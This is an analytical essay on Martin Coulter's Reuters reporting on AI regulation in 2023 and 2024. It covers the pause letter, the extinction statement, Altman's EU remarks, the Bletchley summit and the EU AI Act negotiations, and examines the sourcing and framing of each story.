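# Martin Coulter's Reuters reporting on AI policy and regulation

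## Martin Coulter's career and how Reuters stories are made

Martin Coulter is a London technology journalist who covered Europe for Reuters from late 2022 to the end of 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month after news of his hiring. Over the next two years, the European Union finished its AI Act, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Britain also hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of AI. Politicians who had rarely discussed AI began to argue about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe. Coulter wrote about most of this, often with colleagues, and newspapers and trade sites in several countries reprinted the stories.

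### From local papers to Sifted

Coulter studied politics and international relations at Cambridge. His early employers included the local newspaper publisher Archant, the Evening Standard and Express Newspapers, according to Talking Biz News, a trade site that follows hiring in business journalism. He then became a technology reporter at the Financial Times before moving to Business Insider's London office.

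He spent three years at Business Insider, mostly covering Google. *Reuters hires Coulter to cover European tech* (Roush, 2022), dated 31 October 2022, highlights his stories about Google's growing cloud business and about allegations of bullying inside DeepMind, Google's London AI lab. It also mentions his recent master's degree in international relations from SOAS, part of the University of London.

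The DeepMind story has some relevance to Coulter's later reporting because it concerned a person with a role in AI policy. Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021) summarised Insider's reporting. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, went on leave in July 2019 after staff complained of bullying and public humiliation. At least two incidents reportedly ended in confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. That December, Google made Suleyman its vice president of AI policy. Tech Brew credited Insider without naming a reporter, so the attribution to Coulter comes from Roush.

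Coulter wrote on Bluesky on 2 January 2025 that he would join Sifted, a Financial Times-backed publication about European startups, as news editor "from next week". He still held that job in June 2026, when SXSW London, a technology and culture festival, listed him as a speaker.

### A beat wider than AI

Reuters sells its stories to other publishers, some of which keep a page for each agency reporter whose stories they print. Three of these pages give a fair idea of Coulter's daily work.

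The Japan Times lists ten of his stories, from February 2023 to March 2024. Nine involve AI, but only four are about rules or risks: two on the EU's draft law, one on the open letter that called for a pause in AI development, and one on the Bletchley Park summit. The other five cover advertising, drug trials, the hiring of AI engineers, ChatGPT at work, and a fall in Alphabet's shares after its chatbot Bard made a mistake in an advertisement. The tenth story explains an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

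Three of the eight stories at iTnews, an Australian site for people who run corporate technology, are about AI policy, an even smaller share. The others cover subjects including Amazon's complaints about Microsoft in a British investigation of the cloud market, Apple's app store, a dispute over whether big technology companies should help pay for telecoms networks, and the Digital Services Act, which governs how large platforms moderate content and treat their users. Insurance Journal has ten stories, including one about a $73 million funding round for a London startup that makes software for insurers.

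None of these lists is a fair sample of Coulter's work, since outlets such as the insurance magazine and the IT site pick stories for their own readers. Still, the three lists overlap enough to show that he was a general technology reporter who often wrote about AI policy, not a specialist in AI safety or EU law.

### How to read an agency story

Several people usually work on a Reuters story, and the credits at the top and bottom show who did what. Reuters (2008) explained the system in a handbook that it kept revising until at least 2013. The byline names the reporter or reporters who contributed most and are responsible for most of the content. Those who contributed less are named in an "additional reporting by" line at the end, though a reporter who only got a "no comment" from a spokesman generally gets no credit. The "editing by" line names the last editor to handle the text, or whoever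 changed it most, and never has more than two names. The handbook predates Coulter's time at the agency, so some details may have changed.

Half of the ten stories at Insurance Journal have more than one author. These include all three on the passage of the EU AI Act, which Coulter wrote with Foo Yun Chee, who reports from Brussels, and Supantha Mukherjee, who reports from Stockholm. A joint byline doesn't show which reporter spoke to which official, so it would be a mistake to credit Coulter alone with a particular scoop or phrase.

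Under the handbook, an unnamed source must have direct knowledge of the information or represent an authority that has it. Reporters should describe the source as precisely as the source will allow. In a story about a takeover, "a banker close to the transaction" means somebody directly involved in the deal, while "industry sources" can mean somebody who heard about it second-hand. Reuters bans "sources" with no description, and also "informed sources", because any source it quotes should be informed. A story that rests on one unnamed person needs a supervisor's approval, and reporters may not write "sources" when they have only one.

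"Declined to comment" has a narrower meaning than most readers assume. A reporter cannot write that a spokesman declined to comment if that spokesman gave information off the record. But someone else at the company may have talked, and may even be the story's main source.

Reuters' later *Standards & Values* keeps the core of this guidance but is a little softer in tone. It says a named source is preferable "in most circumstances", whereas the old handbook called anonymous sources "the weakest sources".

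Some headlines also carry a label. "Exclusive" is for the agency's most important stories that no competitor has, and a news editor has to approve the label. "Analysis" is for a piece that identifies a trend and considers what may happen next. The writer of an analysis may make an argument, but has to support it with facts and, except where people dare not speak openly, with named sources. Reuters publishes opinion columns under a separate label, with a disclaimer that the views are not the agency's.

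The International Fact-Checking Network, which assesses fact-checking organisations, has published Reuters' corrections policy in its *Criteria 6.5*. Reuters labels a story "Corrected" when it fixes an error of substance, such as a wrong number or a misquotation that changes the meaning, and "Refile" when it fixes a typing error or something equally small. It withdraws a story only when the story is too flawed to repair. In every case, a line at the top must state exactly what changed and why. Reuters corrected one of its stories about the March 2023 pause letter in this way.

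Many readers see a Reuters story only as a syndicated copy, republished by a client. Under Reuters guidelines archived in March 2023, a client that prints a story more or less as supplied must credit the agency and keep the byline and dateline. A client that mixes Reuters material into its own story need only give "reasonable attribution", which may leave out the reporter's name. Headlines also vary. When Coulter interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, in May 2023, Insurance Journal ran the story under a headline with Hinton's comparison between AI and climate change, while iTnews used "Godfather of AI worried over AI risks". Dates differ by a day or two between sites, and a copy that a client posted before a correction may still contain the error.

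So a headline on a client's site is weak evidence of what Coulter wrote. Body text with his byline and a Reuters credit is much better evidence, though editors will have worked on that too.

### What the stories can reveal about the reporter

Reuters requires its journalists to be neutral. *The Trust Principles*, published by its parent company, Thomson Reuters, lists five commitments that date from 1941, when newspaper associations owned the agency. One is to preserve the company's "integrity, independence, and freedom from bias" at all times. A separate company with 14 to 18 trustees protects these commitments. It has extra votes if anyone tries to take control of Thomson Reuters, and nobody can sell the news business without its consent. These powers are mainly defences against a bad owner. The trustees are only required to meet twice a year, and they do not check stories for bias.

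Reuters tells its journalists to keep their own opinions out of news stories and to attribute any opinion they quote to a named person. It warns them against words such as "fears", "hopes" and "insists", which can suggest that the writer has taken a side. It also concedes that many of the companies it covers are its customers.

A story by Coulter therefore reflects choices he and his editors made about what to cover, whom to interview and which facts to put first. Readers can criticise those choices, which can add up to a slant that nobody intended. But reporting executives' warnings of extinction does not mean that Coulter expects it, and reporting on industry lobbying does not mean that he favours looser rules.

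Very little of the available material is Coulter speaking for himself, and no interview has been found in which he gives his own views on AI regulation. His posts from November 2024 to May 2025, read on a mirror of his Bluesky account, mostly promote Sifted stories by him and his colleagues. He also shared a petition to save a London cinema and a post about the book *Autocracy, Inc.*, but he expressed no view on AI policy in these posts. In June 2025 SXSW London listed him for a session on AI in Europe and India, but it did not state his role or publish any remarks.

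Coulter's silence during his Reuters years means little, because Reuters forbids its correspondents to give personal opinions, even when other media interview them, and expects them to stick largely to what the agency has already reported.

### How an EU law is made

Anyone who followed the EU AI Act through headlines could think that Europe passed it four or five times, because the process has many steps and most of them produce a vote or a "deal".

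Three institutions make the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then amend it separately. Voters elect the Parliament's members, known as MEPs, while the Council consists of ministers from national governments. Both bodies must approve an identical text before it becomes law.

The Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by use. It would ban a few uses, impose detailed duties on "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applicants, and place few or no obligations on most others. That made sense for software with one purpose, but ChatGPT, which appeared 19 months later, fitted this approach badly because the same system can write a poem or screen a CV.

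The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The position included a clause on general-purpose AI but left the detail for later, so the Parliament had the first real chance to respond to ChatGPT. Two MEPs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, led the Parliament's work and had to find a compromise that the other political groups could accept. They were still negotiating in March 2023, and The Japan Times ran Coulter's story that month under the headline "As AI booms, EU lawmakers wrangle over new rules".

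On 11 May 2023 two parliamentary committees backed a text, and on 14 June the full Parliament adopted it as its negotiating position. The Insurance Journal headline "Legislation to Govern AI Takes Another Step in Europe" accurately describes the May vote, which moved the legislation forward but gave companies no new legal duties. The Parliament's text introduced rules for "foundation models", large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. The final law instead uses the term "general-purpose AI models", which covers much the same systems, including those behind ChatGPT.

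The next stage was the trilogue, the closing negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. Small teams meet in private and go through a table that sets the three versions side by side, with another column for the compromise. Reporters depend on leaked drafts and on people in or close to the talks, nearly all of whom want something from the coverage. A government may leak a proposal to kill it, and an MEP may describe a concession as settled to make it harder to withdraw. How a story describes its anonymous sources therefore matters most at this stage.

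The trilogue on the EU AI Act began in June 2023 and ended on Friday 8 December. The Insurance Journal copy of the Reuters story correctly describes the resulting deal as "provisional". The negotiators had agreed on the main points, but officials still had to finish the legal text, and the Parliament and the Council still had to vote. The Parliament voted in March 2024 and the Council in May. The law took effect on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages from February 2025.

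Even then, the makers of general-purpose models did not know exactly what they had to do. The law left much of that to a voluntary code of practice that explains how they can meet their duties. iTnews published Coulter's story about the experts chosen to draft the code on 1 October 2024, almost ten months after the "landmark deal".

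## March to May 2023: the pause letter, EU rules for ChatGPT and Altman's threat to leave

### Warnings about AI risk

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It called for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just launched. Elon Musk signed it, and by 31 March it had more than 1,800 signatures. FLI had cited 12 pieces of research to support its claim that AI poses profound risks to humanity. Coulter reported that day that some of the researchers it cited did not want their work used in this way.

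Coulter has the sole byline on Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Two of the four objectors spoke to him: Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face and a former head of ethical AI research at Google, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an assistant professor at the University of Connecticut. For the other two, Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, he relied on Twitter, where Bender had called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Mitchell, Gebru and Bender co-wrote one cited paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", so the four objectors account for only two of the 12 cited works.

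Mitchell told Coulter that the letter did not make clear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that its priorities suited FLI's supporters. She called ignoring AI's existing harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Dori-Hacohen had argued in a paper the year before that present-day AI could influence decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats, so the danger did not depend on machines reaching human-level intelligence. She also thought it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter that warned of propaganda, given reports that misinformation on Twitter had increased since he bought it.

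Coulter reported the response of FLI's president, Max Tegmark, at length. Tegmark said a citation meant only that FLI thought the researchers endorsed a particular sentence, not the whole letter. He found it "quite hilarious" that people saw the campaign as Musk's attempt to slow down a competitor, and said Musk had no part in the drafting. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in California, was also cited and stood by the letter. He thought it sensible to consider unlikely events that would have devastating consequences. OpenAI, Musk and Twitter did not immediately respond to Coulter's questions.

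"Disown" is a slightly odd verb for the headline, since the four had never supported the campaign. "Musk-backed" is fair, but Reuters had to correct a related claim in the story, changing its description of the Musk Foundation from FLI's primary donor to "a major" donor. Critics were already treating the letter as Musk's project, and the original wording would have made that easier to believe. The Investing.com copy of *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (Coulter, 2023) includes the correction and is dated 5 April, so the error may have stood for up to five days.

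Coulter's 5 May interview with Geoffrey Hinton quoted no one else. Hinton had just left Alphabet, Google's parent company, after a decade so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The full text at Carrier Management (2023), again under Coulter's sole byline, shows that Hinton hedged the "more urgent" claim in the headlines. He said he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", which was a huge risk too, but that AI "might end up being more urgent". He reasoned that people know they should stop burning carbon to deal with climate change, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

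Hinton also disagreed with the pause letter. He shared its signatories' fear of an existential risk and thought the risk close enough to deserve a lot of work and money immediately, but he called a pause "utterly unrealistic". A reader who saw only the headline could easily have taken him for a supporter of the letter. Coulter quoted nobody who doubted the risk itself. The story also misdates Musk's signing of the letter to April, although Coulter had reported on it in March.

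On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement signed by more than 350 people, including Hinton, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and executives from Microsoft and Google. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also names the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Supantha Mukherjee and Coulter wrote the Reuters story on the statement, according to the byline on Insurance Journal's list.

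The reporters wrote that the signatories wanted policymakers to treat the risk of extinction as "at par with" pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a little weaker. It calls reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority alongside" those other risks, and a person could agree with that while thinking nuclear war far more likely. Insurance Journal's *Top AI CEOs, Experts Raise ‘Risk of Extinction’ From AI* (2023) leaves out the statement's sentence, so its readers could not compare the two. The Business Standard's *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI* includes the sentence but has none of the interviews.

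The longer copy quotes only Hendrycks and Tegmark, both of whom had signed. Hendrycks said CAIS had asked many Meta employees to sign and had also invited Musk. Tegmark said the pause letter "mainstreamed pausing" and the new statement would do the same for extinction. The reporters named Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, as a notable absence but did not quote him, and Meta did not immediately respond.

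None of the March objectors appears either, although their complaint about present harms applied even more directly to a statement that mentioned only extinction. Hendrycks answered that complaint on Twitter the same day. According to ANI, an Indian news agency, he wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

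Mukherjee and Coulter also wrote that Musk and his fellow signatories were the first to cite potential risks to society, "in April". The month is again wrong, and the signatories were not the first. Coulter's March story had described Dori-Hacohen's paper from the previous year, which argued that the widespread use of AI already posed serious risks.

### Eleven days in April

The pause letter also had some influence in Brussels. On 28 April, Coulter and Mukherjee described in *Behind EU lawmakers’ challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* how a small group of MEPs had written rules for generative AI systems in 11 days.

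They began in February, when the MEP Dragoş Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. He expected to leave that discussion out of the law altogether. "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator," he said, meaning that data security worried him more than human-like machines.

On Monday 17 April, the dozen MEPs working on the law published an open letter that agreed with parts of the FLI letter and asked world leaders to hold a summit on advanced AI. (Coulter and Mukherjee called the FLI text "Musk's letter", despite what Tegmark had told Coulter about the drafting.) The same day, Tudorache and his co-lead Brando Benifei proposed to colleagues that companies with generative AI systems should have to disclose any copyrighted material used in training. The proposal won cross-party support.

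The MEPs spent the next week on the details. Axel Voss, a conservative, wanted a stricter rule requiring companies to get permission from rights holders before using the data. His colleagues rejected this as too restrictive for a young industry. The new draft was ready on Thursday 27 April. On Friday Tudorache told Reuters he was "positively surprised" at how easily they had agreed.

Coulter and Mukherjee interviewed four lawmakers and two other people close to the discussions. For the events of 17 April, they relied on four people who attended the meetings and asked for anonymity because the talks were sensitive. This sourcing is good by Reuters' own standards, since all four had direct knowledge, but it is weaker evidence of how much agreement there was. The two MEPs quoted by name, Tudorache and the German liberal Svenja Hahn, both liked the outcome. The article does not quote Voss, who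 lost, or anyone from OpenAI, publishing or a national government.

Hahn's remarks also do not quite match the reporters' description of "a rare example of consensus in Brussels". She said people inside and outside the Parliament had called for ChatGPT to be banned or classified as "high-risk". The compromise instead required transparency and quality. Before the committee vote on 11 May, one unnamed source was still waiting "to see if the deal holds", and it did.

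Coulter and Mukherjee contrasted the April draft with the Commission's 2021 proposal, which mentioned the word "chatbot" once. The bigger gap in their story is that it left out the version agreed in between by national governments, which make up the other half of the legislature. According to the press release reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Council of EU* (2022), the governments had added provisions for general-purpose AI, including cases where a company builds such a system into a high-risk product. Some of the requirements for high-risk AI would then apply to the general-purpose system too. The Commission would specify how in a later legal act, after a consultation and an impact assessment.

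EU governments wrote their rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* records that they discussed a definition on 17 May 2022. The lobby group BusinessEurope objected before ministers adopted the text, arguing that broad rules for general-purpose AI went against the law's focus on risky uses. The governments' ambassadors sent the final version to ministers on 25 November, the date on Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later.

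So general-purpose AI would have come up in the trilogue even if the MEPs had written nothing about it. Coulter and Mukherjee's account is accurate about the Parliament and the copyright clause, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the EU had no plans for such models before April 2023. In the reporters' defence, the MEPs did add something new. The Council had put off the hard part, its press release does not mention copyright, and the definition governments discussed in May 2022 gave image and speech recognition as examples, not chatbots that write essays.

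Even within the Parliament, the work may have taken longer than 11 days. In their letter of 17 April, the Members of the European Parliament (2023) said they were determined to write rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". Because the 11 days are counted from that same date, the pledge suggests that the MEPs had already agreed on the principle and spent the 11 days on the content. Coulter and Mukherjee mentioned the letter's call for a summit but left out this pledge, the part most relevant to their story.

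Their description of the copyright clause also made it sound tougher than it was. They wrote that companies would have to "disclose any copyrighted material" used in training, and Reuters repeated the phrase for weeks. The text Parliament adopted in June required a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of such material. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, a summary is far easier to produce than a complete list.

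### Altman's trip to London

Altman toured Europe in the week of 22 May and met political leaders in several capitals. On 24 May he spoke at University College London, and Reuters (2023) reported that OpenAI "might consider leaving Europe" if it could not comply with the AI Act, but would try to comply first. Altman, the only person quoted in the article, told the agency: "The current draft of the EU AI Act would be over-regulating ..." He suggested changing the definition of general-purpose AI systems.

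It is unclear who wrote this story, because the copy at Investing.com names no reporter. The dateline is London, where Coulter worked, but that is not enough to credit him.

Billy Perrigo of Time, who was at the same event, reported more of Altman's remarks in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023). "If we can comply, we will, and if we can’t, we’ll cease operating," Altman told reporters. He added that OpenAI would try but that there were "technical limits to what’s possible". He said the law was "not inherently flawed", although the details mattered. His main worry was that it might classify large models such as GPT-4 as high-risk.

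That is a strange complaint if Altman meant the Parliament's draft, since Hahn had said in April that the compromise did not do this. It fits the Council's version better, because some of the high-risk requirements in that version could apply to general-purpose systems. Neither Reuters nor Perrigo established which text he meant.

The story with Coulter's byline, published a day later, opened by saying that Altman had "threatened" that OpenAI may leave the EU "if the bloc 'overregulated'" (Coulter and Mukherjee, 2023). Along with the verb, the condition for leaving had changed, from OpenAI being unable to comply on Wednesday to the EU regulating too much on Thursday. This made leaving a decision, whereas a company that cannot obey a law has little choice. The Thursday story also left out Altman's promise to try to comply.

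Most of the people quoted on Thursday were MEPs who had worked on the law. Tudorache saw no "dilution happening anytime soon" and invited Altman to the Parliament. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak said MEPs should not let American companies blackmail them, and that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements, its systems were not fit for the European market. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky expected some amendments but did not think the law's direction would change. Nils Rauer, a technology partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, thought OpenAI was unlikely to leave because the EU was "economically too important". Two unnamed sources said Altman had cancelled a visit to Brussels, and OpenAI did not respond.

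Coulter and Mukherjee also reported that Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, had said the draft rules were not up for negotiation. This was bravado, because the Parliament and the governments had not yet begun negotiating.

The reporters wrote in the story that France or Poland could seek amendments "through the Council of Europe", but they meant the Council of the EU. The Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation that includes countries outside the EU and has no vote on EU laws. The Investing.com copy still had the error after an update on 26 May.

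According to the same story, which cites earlier Reuters reporting, some lawmakers had at first proposed banning the use of copyrighted material in training altogether. But in April, Coulter and Mukherjee had described a single proposal, from Voss, to require permission. The later story may be referring to another proposal covered elsewhere by Reuters, or it may be describing Voss's idea carelessly. The difference is large, because companies could still buy licences under a permission rule.

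On Friday 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave". Reuters published at least two versions of the story. *OpenAI has no plans to leave Europe, says CEO Sam Altman*, by Khushi and Mukherjee, contained the tweet and some background. *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*, by Mukherjee and Coulter with further reporting by Foo Yun Chee, was longer and added comments from the MEPs. Lagodinsky was glad that nobody had to "talk the language of threats and ultimatums". Van Sparrentak wanted clear obligations and said that "voluntary codes of conduct are not the European way", though the final law ended up relying on a voluntary code.

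Reuters changed its description of Altman's remarks several times in a week:

| Date | Named reporters | Reuters' description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 May | None | Altman said OpenAI "might consider leaving" if it could not comply |
| 25 May | Coulter and Mukherjee | He "threatened" that it may leave if the EU "overregulated" |
| 26 May | Khushi and Mukherjee, then Mukherjee and Coulter | He reversed a "threat" to leave if complying became too hard |
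| 30 May | Mukherjee and Coulter | He "threatened to leave Europe" and then reversed his stance |

By the end of May the condition had gone. Reuters was not alone in calling the remarks a threat. Breton tweeted that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", as Malay Mail (2023) reported, and the German broadcaster DW (2023) described Altman's Friday tweet as a U-turn. Others were more cautious. PTI's *OpenAI boss downplays fears ChatGPT maker could leave Europe over AI rules* (2023) described Altman only as "downplaying" worries about an exit. The Decoder (2023), a German site about AI, thought he was "just stating the obvious", although people could take it as a threat or a warning. It doubted that OpenAI had ever planned to leave a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

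Both readings have some merit. Taken literally, Altman's words describe what any company does when it cannot meet a legal requirement. But he said them while the law could still be changed, in the same conversations where he called the draft excessive and proposed an amendment. A politician hearing that would reasonably take it as pressure. On this reading, Altman did not really reverse himself on Friday, because he had never announced a plan to leave, but he did withdraw the pressure.

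"Threat" is therefore a defensible interpretation, but Coulter and Mukherjee presented it as fact and left out the words a reader would need to judge it. The first Reuters story did not use the word. The reporters could have left that accusation to the MEPs, who were free to call it blackmail.

Later evidence gives the critics some support. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents to show that the company had sought a weaker law while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act* reported that OpenAI had successfully argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk. The company replied that policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022 and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

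## June to December 2023: the Bletchley Park summit and the EU AI Act deal

The Japan Times and Insurance Journal list no summer 2023 stories by Coulter about AI rules. The closest is an August piece on the Digital Services Act. Another, written with Richa Naidu and Jason Lange, covered a poll in which 28% of respondents said they regularly used ChatGPT at work. Coulter returned to AI policy in October, as Britain prepared its summit and the trilogue on the AI Act ran into trouble.

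### Before the summit

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, had announced the summit in June. In his Reuters preview, *Britain aims for global leadership role with AI safety summit*, Coulter asked why Britain should host it. Sunak wanted post-Brexit Britain to be an arbiter between the United States, China and the EU. Marc Warner, who runs the London AI firm Faculty, thought this sensible because none of the three would be happy for another to host. Matt Clifford, one of the two chief organisers, kept expectations low: "We're not making laws, we're not making treaties."

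The agenda included the possibility that humans lose control of AI. Stephanie Hare, a researcher in technology ethics, told Coulter that most people she spoke to were "baffled" by Britain's approach. Brando Benifei thought the summit might have "a different concept of safety" from the AI Act, which centred on fundamental rights. Coulter reported that neither Benifei nor Dragoş Tudorache had received an invitation, but did not mention that both had joined other MEPs in April in asking world leaders for a summit on advanced AI.

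Coulter also wrote in the preview that Geoffrey Hinton had warned of "a more urgent threat to humanity than climate change", omitting the "might" Hinton had used in their May interview.

### "China, U.S. and EU agree to work together"

*Britain brings together political and tech leaders to talk AI* (Sandle and Coulter, 2023) introduced the summit on its opening day, 1 November. Its best material was about China. Jane Hartley, the US ambassador in London, told Reuters that Britain, "not the U.S.", had invited Beijing.

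The Japan Times ran the main story of the day under a headline that began "China, U.S. and EU agree to work together". The newspaper lists it under Coulter's name but does not show whether he had co-authors. Aaj News' *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces the full text without a byline.

The headline is accurate. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories, including China, "resolve to work together in an inclusive manner". But the story also reported them as saying that countries needed to "establish a common approach on oversight", and the Declaration contains no such agreement. The signatories planned to build "respective risk-based policies" and accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. On common principles and codes of conduct, they only noted "the relevance of cooperation,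 where appropriate". The word "oversight" appears once, in a list of issues that need attention, where it means human oversight of AI systems.

The signatories described the risks in fairly strong terms, though they did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or problems of control. They admitted that nobody fully understands these models' capabilities, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also called bias, privacy and fairness "critically important", which partly answers the complaint that Britain cared only about distant risks.

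The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to very little. It created no regulator, required no testing of models and set no deadlines. It only "encourage[d]" companies to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The signatories resolved to support a research network but did not promise money for it.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that the apparent breakthrough was not a real one, because governments had already reached a global agreement on AI ethics in 2021 at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. This is a good argument against treating China's presence as a first, but a weaker one against the passage on catastrophic harm from frontier models, which was probably the newest part of the Declaration.

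China's part in the summit also looked smaller a day later. Virgin Radio Dubai's *Developers, governments agree on testing to help manage AI risks*, which has no byline, describes an agreement between leading AI companies and "like-minded" governments to test new models before and after release. China did not sign this agreement, which had more practical content than the Declaration.

### The closing analysis and the safety institutes

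Coulter and Sandle (2023) gave a more sober account in *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope*. They wrote in the first sentence that a global plan for overseeing AI "remains a long way off", and supported this with evidence of rivalry. Bruno Le Maire, France's economy minister, warned against leaving all the technology and companies in one country. Vera Jourova, a vice-president of the European Commission, said, "I came here to sell our AI Act." Some attendees thought the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, had upstaged Sunak with a speech in London on AI's short-term risks.

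The analysis left out the testing agreement. It also conflicts with the Virgin Radio Dubai text on whether China attended the second day. According to that text, China "was not present on Thursday", but Coulter and Sandle cited the Chinese ministry as saying that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, joined a ministerial roundtable that day. They added that he stayed away from the public events, which may explain the discrepancy.

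Coulter and Sandle's analysis was one-sided about open-source AI. Attendees had told them that it was a recurring worry in the private sessions, and they quoted Elon Musk and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio on the dangers but nobody in favour. Yet Wu had called in his opening speech for making AI available "on open source terms", according to a story that Coulter and Sandle reported and William James wrote (Coulter, Sandle and James). The analysis used a different line from that speech, about every country's equal right to develop AI, to illustrate tension between China and the West. The open-source remark would have shown a real disagreement about policy.

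These stories contain little about the founding of the AI Safety Institute. Coulter and Sandle reported that Britain had announced its institute a week before the Americans announced theirs, and that Nigel Toon, head of the British chip firm Graphcore, found the American timing "fascinating". They treated the two institutes as another sign of competition and did not explain what either would do. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the British one would test the safety of new types of AI and make the existing Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. Google DeepMind, whose models the institute would want to test, had agreed to be a partner.

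The four main summit stories quote or paraphrase these people:

| Story | Named reporters | People and roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preview, October | Coulter | Clifford, organiser; Hare, ethics researcher; Warner, AI executive; Benifei, MEP; Jeremy Hunt, British finance minister (from a Politico interview); an EU spokesperson |
| Opening day | Sandle and Coulter | Michelle Donelan, British technology minister; Hartley, US ambassador; François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian innovation minister |
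| "China, U.S. and EU agree" | Coulter, perhaps with others | Wu, Chinese vice minister; Musk; Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind co-founder; Donelan; Hartley; Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of Builder.ai |
| Closing analysis | Coulter and Sandle | Le Maire, French minister; Jourova, European Commission; Toon, chip executive; Wu; Musk; Bengio, AI scientist |

Everyone here except Hare and Bengio is a politician, an official or a business person. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and other developing countries signed the Declaration, but Wu is the only person in the four stories who speaks for a government outside Europe and North America. Suleyman's description is also out of date. By then he was running another AI company, Inflection, which gave him a direct interest in his claim that current models posed no "significant catastrophic harms".

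### The fight over foundation models

Negotiations on the AI Act were stalling while ministers met at Bletchley. Spain, which chaired the Council's work that autumn, had proposed some rules for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful, and the Parliament supported the idea. Then, at a meeting of economy ministers in Rome on 30 October, France persuaded Germany and Italy to back a different plan, according to Reuters' *Generative AI a stumbling block in EU legislation talks* (2023). That copy has no byline, so Coulter may not have written it. The talks broke down on 10 November.

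The three governments wanted what they called "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that a code, rather than rules in the law, would govern foundation models, and that there would be no EU sanctions at first. In their joint paper, the governments argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself, because the risk comes from how people use it. This was consistent with the Commission's original proposal.

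The governments also had companies to protect. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building foundation models and objected to the tiers. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes the governments' position to pressure from these firms and dismisses the proposed code as lofty principles with no external checks or penalties. The criticism about penalties is a little unfair, since the governments wanted to delay sanctions, not rule them out for good. But the "mandatory" code would have been hard to distinguish from a voluntary one in its first years, when nobody could enforce it.

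The Parliament's negotiators would accept a code only in addition to binding duties. Developers would have to give technical information to the businesses that build on their models, because those businesses could not otherwise meet their own obligations. Models with "systemic risk", those powerful enough to cause widespread harm, would face binding rules on testing, evaluation and cybersecurity.

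Philipp Hacker, a law professor, put the economic case for this well in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), arguing that it is cheaper to correct a fault once in the underlying model than a thousand times in the products that use it. He cited an estimate that compliance would make up about 1% of total development costs, even for fairly advanced models. If that is roughly right, the rules would not have crippled Mistral. It is also hard to see how the product-only approach would deal with a model that helps somebody make a weapon, since the danger comes from the model's own capabilities.

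### Altman's dismissal

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Four days later, in *OpenAI CEO's ouster brings EU regulatory debate into focus*, Coulter and Mukherjee (2023) connected the firing to the dispute in Brussels. They wrote that "lawmakers and experts" saw it as proof of the need for strict rules.

Three people support that claim, all of whom favoured binding rules. Benifei told Reuters that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, pointed to a lack of transparency and dependence on a few companies. Gary Marcus, an AI expert at New York University, had written on X that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves when their own governance was "deeply conflicted". Coulter and Mukherjee described the French, German and Italian position in one sentence, without giving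 the reasons for it or quoting anyone who held it.

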